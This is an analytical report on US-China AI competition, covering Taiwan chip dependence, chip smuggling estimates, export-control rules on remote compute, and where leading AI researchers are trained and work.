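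Estimates of the economic damage show a smaller difference between the two countries. A 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce American output by 11% and China's by 16%, about 1.5 times as much, according to a New York Times report relayed by Finviz. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would stop much more than the chip trade, would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

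For frontier AI alone, the United States is probably more exposed than China to the loss of Taiwan. Taiwan packages nearly all the chips that American developers install each year, while China can't legally buy most of them and has its own production. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, also concludes that a conflict in Taiwan would threaten the American AI industry.

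Even so, the United States would not immediately lose its lead if it stopped getting new chips. It would start with about 32 million H100-equivalents, 72% of the mid-2026 world total of about 44 million, while China would start with 4.4 million. If Huawei's planned 880,000 for 2026 is 80% of Chinese output, China makes about 1.1 million a year. At that rate, China would need about 25 years to catch up, or less than five if its output doubled every year. These estimates don't account for chips wearing out, and they assume that China could keep getting the foreign parts it now uses, which a war would make difficult.

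Mutual losses on this scale might help to prevent a war. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) consider whether a Dutch lithography machine could deter a war over Taiwan better than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. But deterrence depends on leaders believing that they would lose more than they would gain. Larger potential losses give China more reason to avoid a crisis, but also more reason to build factories that would reduce its losses in the next one.

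### What China can withhold

China has leverage at the beginning of the supply chain, in minerals, and near the end, in circuit boards. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy come from China, as do some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. Rare earths go into polishing compounds and the magnets inside precision machines. Even a 5% share can matter, because a factory may be unable to run without a material that accounts for a tiny part of its costs.

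China also makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, on which manufacturers mount chips and other components. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter from a commission that advises Congress, says that losing Chinese boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. That may well be true for the first months, but other countries make the other half of the boards, and factories in Taiwan, Japan and South-East Asia could expand. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, so it has less reason to discuss how quickly buyers would adjust.

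China has already used its control of minerals. It banned some mineral exports to the United States in December 2024 and began to restrict seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it imitated the American foreign direct product rule by introducing licences for foreign goods that contain traces of Chinese material. China suspended most of the restrictions until late 2026, but *Global Supply Chain Risk Assessment* notes that the laws behind them remain in place.

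China's leverage is likely to fade faster than America's. Several countries have rare-earth ores and could build refineries within a few years if they accepted the cost and pollution, but nobody outside the Netherlands has built a commercial extreme ultraviolet machine, despite having had decades to do so. In the short term, however, China could do enough damage to make Washington hesitate. *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, 2026) cites fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason the US government may never fully enforce its controls.

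### How many restricted chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Epoch AI combined a calculation based on chips that went missing outside China with one based on the market for restricted chips inside the country.

Public allegations outside China account for about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least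 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites showed only about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

A gap in an inventory does not prove that the chips are in China, and no court has ruled on most of the allegations. But investigators probably miss many cases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of chip movements in six months of public records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

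Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China depend heavily on how much of the smuggling investigators have detected. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the known cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports, as Epoch AI does in its middle case, leaves about 150,000. If investigators have detected a quarter of the smuggling, the true total is about 600,000. If they have detected 80%, it is 190,000, and if they have detected only 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation of these cases gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI set that rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable but can't establish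 the true rate.

The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters have counted dozens of sellers, some of whom described deals for a few hundred chips and others for thousands. The result is a median of 700,000 and a wider range, up to 2.3 million. The two medians are close, which is encouraging, but the calculations share assumptions and use several of the same cases.

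The agreement between research groups also calls for caution, because their estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 H100-equivalents is well inside Epoch AI's range, but ChinaTalk built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled part of its method on the same work. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

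Trade data provides a more independent check. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records. At the prices in Epoch AI's known cases, that sum would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. This assumes that all the money was spent on restricted AI servers, but ordinary servers and goods that passed through a third place could explain some of the gap.

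Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers suspected of violating export controls (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The shipment was worth less than 0.5% of the trade gap, so it shows that Malaysia sometimes acts, but not that it has stopped most of the trade.

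SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, gives a higher total. It reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and that public trade data for 2026 alone shows at least $11 billion of such goods. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as at xAI's Colossus, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. If the chips were all B300s, at about two kilowatts each, they would equal nearly 1.9 million H100s in computing power. SemiAnalysis's total includes most of another year, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's lower median.

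The $11 billion would buy about 500,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents at the same prices as before. If the figure is right, smugglers moved at least as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, when Epoch AI's median estimate was 480,000. The best evidence for the figure is that servers moving from Indonesia and Malaysia to China had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than most ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues also note that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. This is weaker evidence, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the trade category includes ordinary servers. They sell a fuller version of their data to clients, so outsiders can check only part of the total.

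Enforcement has depended on politics as well as on detecting violations, and strong legal powers are of limited use if officials hesitate for months to apply them. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after a call from Nvidia's general counsel. The department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026, after the reports became public.

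### China's share with and without smuggled chips

Smuggling makes a large difference to China's total but a smaller one to the world's. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 allow a comparison on the same date. Its median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100-equivalents.

The known and alleged cases came to about 300,000, or roughly a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself. That puts China's legal and domestic stock at

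300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The world total of 22 million already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia originally sold them, so adding them to China's stock doesn't change it. The last column below compares China with the five largest American owners, which held 71% of the world's compute at that time.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | China's share of the world | Top five American owners' multiple of China |
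|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5.5% | 13 |
| Median, 660,000 | 1.86 million | 8.5% | 8 |
| Upper bound, 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 12.7% | 6 |

The inputs are rounded, so the shares are approximate. If the "3%" were really 2.5% or 3.5%, China's share without smuggled chips would be 4.5% or 6.4%. The table also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

In the median estimate, smuggling gave China 55% more compute than it would have had otherwise. At the upper bound, it more than doubled China's compute. With this much smuggling, export controls are a poor way to keep advanced chips out of China entirely, but they have been much better at preserving the American lead. Even at the upper bound, the five American companies have nearly six times as much compute as all of China.

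The median is also about as much compute as xAI had at the time, and xAI trained frontier models. But xAI could concentrate its chips in a few large data centres. Many of the known Chinese purchases were for a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which are useful for experiments and serving customers but hard to combine in one large training run. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make it plausible that a few bulk buyers still assembled large clusters.

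### What China could buy legally

The US government has never tried to stop every chip sale to China. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the government began requiring a licence to export them. By Epoch AI's measure, those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, a third of the median estimate for smuggled chips.

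China therefore paid about $82,000 for each H100-equivalent of legal H20 compute. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and would cost only $36,000 even if the black market doubled it. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the H20, which has fast memory and runs finished models better than its arithmetic speed suggests. But restrictions on performance still create a strong incentive to smuggle, because a buyer who wants arithmetic for training gets much more of it per dollar from a forbidden chip.

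Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and Beijing then restricted imports itself. American licences for the stronger H200 later allowed some sales. When Beijing refuses chips that Washington is willing to sell, American permission has little effect on supply. Refusing them leaves China with less compute in the short run, but guarantees customers for Huawei and its smaller competitors.

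### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent overseas chips that it was not allowed to import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, did not count providing computing capacity over a network as an export. It took that position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If the chip stayed in Malaysia, for example, only questions and answers crossed the border, so no controlled object reached China.

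The new rule, in force since 19 November, leaves much of that legal theory in place and regulates the chips instead. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS (2026) says the aim is to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

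"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, either at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. To find a chip's score, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this gives about 1,980 × 8 = 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A cluster of that size, running at a third of its peak, would take more than seven years to complete the trillion-parameter training run described at the start. Small customers can therefore keep renting chips, while frontier training and large public services need a licence. Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips is far above the limit.

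According to Morrison Foerster, two provisions broaden the rule. It applies if an owner changes a chip's use after the original sale, and it covers controlled American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. But it formally abolishes most of a January 2025 regulation that would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled some models' trained parameters.

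Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". Washington's main threat is therefore to refuse them new chips. This threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to expand, but weaker for one that already has enough chips for several years. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over the rule's statements that some earlier rental arrangements were already unlawful.

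Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, within weeks of the new rule, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans. These reports are evidence of early caution, and some shipments may resume once companies obtain licences. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American courts would at least have jurisdiction over the machines there.

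Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimates that if Washington enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the American advantage in 2027 would rise from 6:1 to 12:1. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7:1 in 2027 and fall to between 3:1 and 5:1 by 2030.

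By 2030, China's chip production matters more than American enforcement. Under strict controls, Rhodium Group expects the American advantage to grow to 17 to one if China struggles to expand production, but to fall to five to one if the expansion goes well. It also expects a five-to-one advantage under the looser policy if Chinese production disappoints. The United States can make the next few years much harder for Chinese developers by withholding chips, but how long its advantage lasts depends increasingly on machines and memory that China is learning to make.

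## Where the leading AI researchers are trained and work

By the best available count, more of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a think tank, followed the careers of more than 10,000 people who had papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most selective AI conferences. They report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* that 41% of this group worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. The US government can block chip exports to China, but it cannot similarly control researchers who trained in China and never left.

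### How Carnegie China counted researchers

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Authors submit papers through the website OpenReview, where they also list their degrees and jobs. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process these histories and had people check the results. They kept the 10,280 authors (40%) whose histories ran from first degree to current employer, and recorded where each one earned that degree and where they work now. "Chinese-origin" in their figures means having a first degree from China.

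The series began at MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) explains that the first edition covered 675 researchers who wrote 175 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019. At that time, 59% of them worked for American institutions and 11% for Chinese ones.

These are shares of a conference that has grown fourfold, from 1,428 papers in 2019. The United States' share fell, but if the samples are representative, the number of authors working there rose from roughly 3,200 to 8,800 in six years, while the number in China rose from about 600 to 10,400.

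### Why China leads although researchers still move to the United States

People correctly cite the Carnegie figures to show both that China leads and that the United States is the main destination for talent. The counts below come from 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean news report on the study, except for the number of American first degrees, which follows from the other three American figures.

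| Authors in the 2025 sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree there | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| Left to work elsewhere | 1,847 | 155 |
| Came from elsewhere | 118 | 2,300 |
| Work there now | 4,174 | 3,514 |

The United States gained 2,145 more researchers than it lost, while China lost 1,729 more than it gained. But China started with more than four times as many graduates, so it could lose three in ten of them and still employ more researchers than the United States. Most of that difference comes from the size of its universities. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in the Washington Post.

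About 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample work in the United States, roughly 30 for every American-origin researcher in China. The ratio was 46 to one in 2022, but the drop is weak evidence of a change because the earlier sample was small. It had about 460 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, which implies only about ten American-origin researchers in China. Three more in China would have lowered the ratio to about 36 to one, and three fewer would have raised it to about 66 to one.

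China's share of the workforce rose after 2022 because Chinese universities supplied a larger share of the authors (57% in 2025, up from 46%) and a larger share of those graduates worked in China (69%, up from 57%). Either change alone would have raised China's share of the workforce from 27% to about 33%.

The share of Chinese graduates who work in the United States fell from 32% to 21%. The proportion of America's researchers who have a Chinese first degree still rose by four percentage points, because the American-trained group shrank even faster as a share of the conference. Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) wrongly describes this rise as an increase in the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States.

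The Carnegie Endowment suggests that more Chinese graduates are staying in China because jobs are easier to find in its growing AI industry and because American visa rules have become stricter. Ma told reporters that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have made that industry "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but career histories show only where people went, not why, so they can't be used to tell how much each reason matters. The latest American restrictions have probably had little effect on the figures so far, because most of these researchers chose where to study or work years ago.

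The figures also help assess Jensen Huang's claim about half of the world's AI researchers, which he has worded in three ways. Half or more of this group came from China, but fewer than half of them work there.

### How concentrated talent is

The Chinese and American shares set a lower limit on the concentration index for talent, just as they did for compute:

H ≥ 0.406² + 0.342² = 0.165 + 0.117 = 0.282

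The effective number of countries is therefore at most 3.5. Adding South Korea, Britain, Singapore and the rest of Europe barely changes the result, since none has more than 7%. For compute by location, the index is at least 0.53 and the effective number of countries is below two. Talent is much less concentrated than compute, and a different country leads in each.

In 2022 the same calculation gave 0.271² + 0.464² = 0.289. The index hardly changed in three years, so it does not show the main development, which is that the United States and China swapped ranks.

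Training has become more concentrated than employment. By country of first degree, the lower limit on the concentration index rose from 0.25 in 2022 to 0.35 in 2025, so the effective number of countries fell from at most 3.9 to at most 2.9. Other countries increasingly depend on Chinese universities to train their AI researchers.

### South Korea, Singapore, India and Europe

The remaining quarter of researchers are spread across many countries. The retention rate in the table is the share of a place's graduates who work there.

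| | First degrees, 2022 | First degrees, 2025 | Working there, 2025 | Retention rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.3% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 69% |
| United States | 19.8% | 13.3% | 34.2% | 89% |
| Europe | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 60% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 77% |

South Korea has about as many of these researchers per head as the United States. It keeps most of its own graduates, and its technical university KAIST rose from fifteenth to third among the institutions where the authors work. But it attracts few people from abroad. The shares in the table imply that only about 35 of its 487 researchers took their first degree elsewhere, so it still loses more than it gains.

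Singapore, with about six million people, employs 271 of the researchers (2.6%), over four times as many per head as the United States. Its two main universities, the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, ranked 25th and 29th in 2022 and now rank 13th and 16th.

India's share of first degrees fell from 6.2% to 4.0%, and a smaller proportion of its graduates now work in the United States. No Indian institution was among the top 30 in either year. India trained about 410 of the 2025 authors, but fewer authors work in India than in Singapore, which has 271.

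Europe is doing slightly better than the Carnegie Endowment's word "falter" suggests. ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top institutions, and four in ten European graduates leave. But if both European shares exclude Britain, which 헤럴드경제 lists separately with 3.0% of the workforce, Europe had a small net gain, with about 260 people leaving and about 310 arriving.

These smaller shares matter most to those who think only a coalition can control frontier AI. The United States, Europe, Britain and South Korea together employ about 49% of the researchers, while China employs 41%. But that lead is small compared with their lead in chips, and no alliance can cut off China's supply of researchers, because China trains more than half of them.

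### What conference authors reveal about frontier laboratories

NeurIPS authors are a doubtful stand-in for the people who build frontier models. The leading American laboratories publish less than they used to, so an engineer who trains unreleased models at OpenAI may never appear in the data. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the ten largest employers of NeurIPS authors, with Google first. By 2025 only Google was left, in seventh place, behind four Asian universities, MIT and Stanford. The change reflects growth at universities and probably also greater secrecy at companies, so it doesn't show that Google's research got worse.

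The sampling method may add to the problem. Earlier editions used a random sample of papers and took author information from LinkedIn and personal websites, whereas the new one includes only people with complete OpenReview profiles. Students may fill in their profiles more carefully than company staff do. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives some sign of this. It reports a separate ranking of affiliations at the same conference, in which Google is second, after Tsinghua.

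A second check supports the same conclusion. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 51% of NeurIPS 2025 authors started out in China, six percentage points below the Carnegie figure. If 51% is right, and graduates of each origin are as likely to work in each country as they were in the Carnegie sample, China and the United States each employ about 36% of the authors.

China's lead is therefore fragile. It would disappear if authors in China were only 19% more likely than those in the United States to have a complete profile. The trend since 2022 is much more robust, because authors in China would have to be twice as likely to have a complete profile for the United States to have kept its whole lead, and nothing suggests a bias that large. MacroPolo's figures for 2022 (42% for the United States and 28% for China) differ slightly from those Carnegie now gives for that year (46% and 27%),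 but the four-point difference in the US share is too small to explain its twelve-point fall.

Counting authors also gives each one equal weight, so Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, counts as much as a student with one joint paper. NeurIPS authors are also a less select group than the Carnegie Endowment suggests by calling them the "Navy Seals" of the field. There are 25,000 of them, and the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2025, compared with a fifth in 2019.

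China tends to compare better with the United States when the group of researchers counted is broader. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one, but the ratio is only 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors. The United States has been ahead in narrower groups, with 57% of the top 2% of researchers working there in 2022, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, which cites MacroPolo. In a preliminary look at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about 25% of the work in a wider tier.

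Those narrow figures are old, and China has improved quickly since. A researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025. Still, the data are much better evidence that China has plenty of excellent researchers than that it has more of the few hundred people who know how to train the best models.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek offers a more direct test, because it publishes long author lists for models close to the frontier. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) looked up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue that builds career histories from the affiliations printed on research papers. OpenAlex had affiliations for 201 of the 223. Of these 201, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been at an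 American institution at some point, most of them for just one year.

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update, written with a Stanford institute, adds DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4. The list grew to 356 people, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions. The number with American ties rose to 80, or 30%. The update says that most of the earlier findings have "sharpened", but on these two measures DeepSeek's researchers look slightly more international than before. Their median citation count rose from 249 to 681, partly because DeepSeek's own papers had become famous.

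Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can produce frontier researchers without American help and that the United States fails to keep the Chinese researchers it trains. DeepSeek's author lists are good evidence for the first conclusion but poor evidence for the second. The update found that 70% of the listed researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. But anyone who works for DeepSeek has very probably chosen to live in China, and those who stayed in California are on other companies' author lists. Sheehan and Zhuang instead started with 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later.

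The career histories also contain obvious errors. The American affiliations that OpenAlex lists for DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a cancer centre, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and OpenAlex has probably merged some of their records. It shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he took his degrees at Zhejiang University and built his companies in China. It also lists Daya Guo, another leading author, in Britain and New York State. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study* checked public profiles and found that Guo took both his degrees at Sun Yat-sen University in southern China, the second in a joint programme with Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia.

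The two editions also give different figures for the core team, the 31 people credited on every paper. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so the 31 should be the same people in both editions. Yet the first edition lists 14 of the 28 with known histories as having been only at Chinese institutions, compared with ten of the 31 in the second. A few may have gone abroad in between, but revisions to the catalogue are a more likely explanation.

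Some profiles merge people who share a name. These errors mostly add foreign employers to the records of people who never left China, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers is probably above 54%. They also make the finding that authors with American ties are the most accomplished unreliable. Those authors average 4,108 citations, but some of the citations may belong to a doctor or a climate scientist with the same name.

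Work done at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory is also hard to classify by country. He Kaiming was working there when he and his colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual networks, a design that most later AI models borrowed from. That work would be credited to China if counted by location, but to the United States if counted by the employer's headquarters, which is how Sheehan and Zhuang classify people. He is now a professor at MIT and works for Google DeepMind.

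### How China recruits foreigners and restricts its own researchers

China has had little success so far in attracting foreign AI researchers. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But only 118 of the 4,174 researchers in China, or under 3%, took their first degree elsewhere, and some of those are probably Chinese citizens who studied abroad and came home. In the United States, 65% of researchers took their first degree elsewhere. The data are from 2025, which is too early to judge the newest incentives fairly.

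Beijing has done more to keep the researchers it has. Some prominent DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports, according to The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector*. Since early 2026 the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also need permission to go abroad, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays these reports from Bloomberg, whose sources expect the restrictions to cover more people. The sources say officials became more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced it to undo.

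The restrictions now have a broader legal basis. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the authorities bar citizens from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). They target executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, according to a report by the news agency Kyodo, relayed in RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*. How strictly officials will apply them is still unclear.

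Exit bans give China direct control over people and could stop a rival from hiring away a whole team. They are less suited to reducing the outflow in the Carnegie data, because Chinese researchers have typically gone to the United States for a doctorate, long before they would be listed as strategic personnel. Bloomberg suggests that the rules may lead ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to leave. If many leave early, China will keep the senior people who already know how to train a large model but lose more of the students who would have replaced them.

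## What the foreign-born share of American AI labs shows

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other leading American developers publish no figures on how many of their staff come from abroad or lack American citizenship. Arguments about foreign talent at the labs therefore rely on data about other groups, such as professors, recent PhD graduates and company founders. In most of these groups, half to three-quarters of people are immigrants or studied abroad. This makes it very probable that American AI depends on immigration, but these researchers' skills add to the American lead while they work in California.

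### What stands in for workforce figures

The most quoted figure, 70%, comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 researchers at American institutions who published the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines both measures. The lists overlapped, so they covered 217 people in total. CSET then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and similar sources, and classed 70% of them as foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty of the researchers came from China, 14 from India, ten from Britain and nine from Taiwan.

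The career information behind this finding, which articles often date to 2023, stops in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 74% of the 217 held university posts while they were publishing, and most were late in their careers or had retired. The definition is also broad, since an American with one graduate degree from Oxford counts as foreign-educated, but CSET left unclear cases out of the foreign group, which lowers the figure. The 70% is good evidence that immigrants were central to American AI research in the 2010s, but poor evidence about the engineers who train models at OpenAI today.

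Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, get closer to the companies. They followed 1,757 people who earned AI-related PhDs at 20 top American universities between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 918 (52%) had a first degree from abroad, which is how Fry and Glennon define an immigrant. That method misses people who moved to America as children or for college. In a survey of the graduates, it correctly identified 81% of the real immigrants and wrongly labelled 2% of the others. If *t* is the true immigrant share and those error rates hold for the whole group, then

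0.81*t* + 0.02(1 − *t*) = 0.522, so *t* ≈ 0.64.

Only 14% of the graduates answered the survey, so 64% is approximate.

Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon relied on immigrants even more than the universities did. At least half of the graduates each company hired were immigrants. Between 38% and 55% came from developing countries in Asia, nearly all from China and India, and another 12–26% came from elsewhere abroad. These hiring records are the best available substitute for data on the AI labs themselves, because they come from companies that build large models. But Anthropic did not exist until 2021, and OpenAI was still small when these graduates chose their first jobs.

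Meta's superintelligence lab is the most striking case but the least representative. Fry and Glennon, citing a news report, say that all 11 of the top scientists it hired at its launch in 2025 were immigrants, almost all with American PhDs. These hires were far from a random sample of frontier researchers, because one company chose them in one burst of hiring, and star researchers tend to recruit people they already know. If they had been a random sample, an immigrant share below about 76% would be unlikely, since it would produce 11 out of 11 less than one time in 20.

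Immigrants founded or co-founded 60% of leading American AI start-ups. If every start-up had three founders, each with the same chance of being an immigrant, a chance of only 26% would produce that figure. Many AI start-ups also build products on other companies' models. The figure therefore shows that immigrants help to start a large share of American AI companies, but it can't be used to estimate the share of staff who are immigrants.

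| Group | Share from abroad | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 217 leading researchers, to 2022 | 70% | mostly professors, broad definition |
| AI PhD graduates, 2014–2018 | 52%, or about 64% if corrected | too early for today's labs |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors working in the US | 65% | many students, few laboratory engineers |
| Meta's first 11 superintelligence hires | 100% | tiny and hand-picked |
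| Leading AI start-ups | 60% have an immigrant founder | counts companies, not people |

American reliance on foreign-educated researchers doesn't seem to be growing. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, 69% of the sampled NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019 had a first degree from outside the United States. The share in 2025 was 65%, although the two samples used different methods.

None of these groups shows how many people are foreign nationals, the category that matters most for state power. CSET explicitly makes no claim about anyone's immigration status. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) says that foreign nationals make up a large portion of the technical staff at every leading AI company, which is a reasonable guess, but it gives no source.

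### From foreign-born staff to "no monopoly"

People who cite these figures as evidence against an American monopoly on frontier talent usually reason that other countries must be able to produce such talent, because so many of the best researchers in American labs come from abroad.

China and India clearly produce students who can reach the frontier. But most of the immigrants in these samples took their doctorates in the United States, where they learned to do research and met the companies that hired them. Their careers are therefore weak evidence that other countries can turn graduates into frontier researchers without American help. DeepSeek's authors, more than half of whom have worked only in China, are much better evidence that China can.

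The foreign-born share of American AI labs can't by itself settle whether the United States has a monopoly on talent. The country plainly has no monopoly on raising researchers, but it could still have one on employing them. If every frontier researcher in the world came from abroad and worked in San Francisco, the foreign-born share would be 100%, and no other country could build a frontier model. If American labs employed only people from Ohio while Beijing had an equally good workforce of its own, the share would be zero, and there would be no American monopoly. The large number of strong researchers already working in China does count against a monopoly.

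A high foreign-born share is a weakness because it leaves American labs dependent on decisions they don't control. Researchers may go home, students may choose another country, and the US government may turn them away. If any of these happened on a large scale, the same talent would be spread over more countries.

### How many leave

Few of the Chinese researchers already in the United States have left. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 of them from 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. Among those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still in doctoral or postdoctoral posts.

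With a sample of 100, the true rate of staying could be from about 79% to 92%. The measured rate may also be slightly too high, since someone who moved to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as staying. But these researchers had many reasons to leave. Visa renewals became slow and uncertain after 2018, prosecutors charged a series of Chinese scientists in cases that often collapsed, and the pandemic cut most flights between the two countries. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Few of the researchers in the sample left in those years, which is good evidence that the United States retains talent well.

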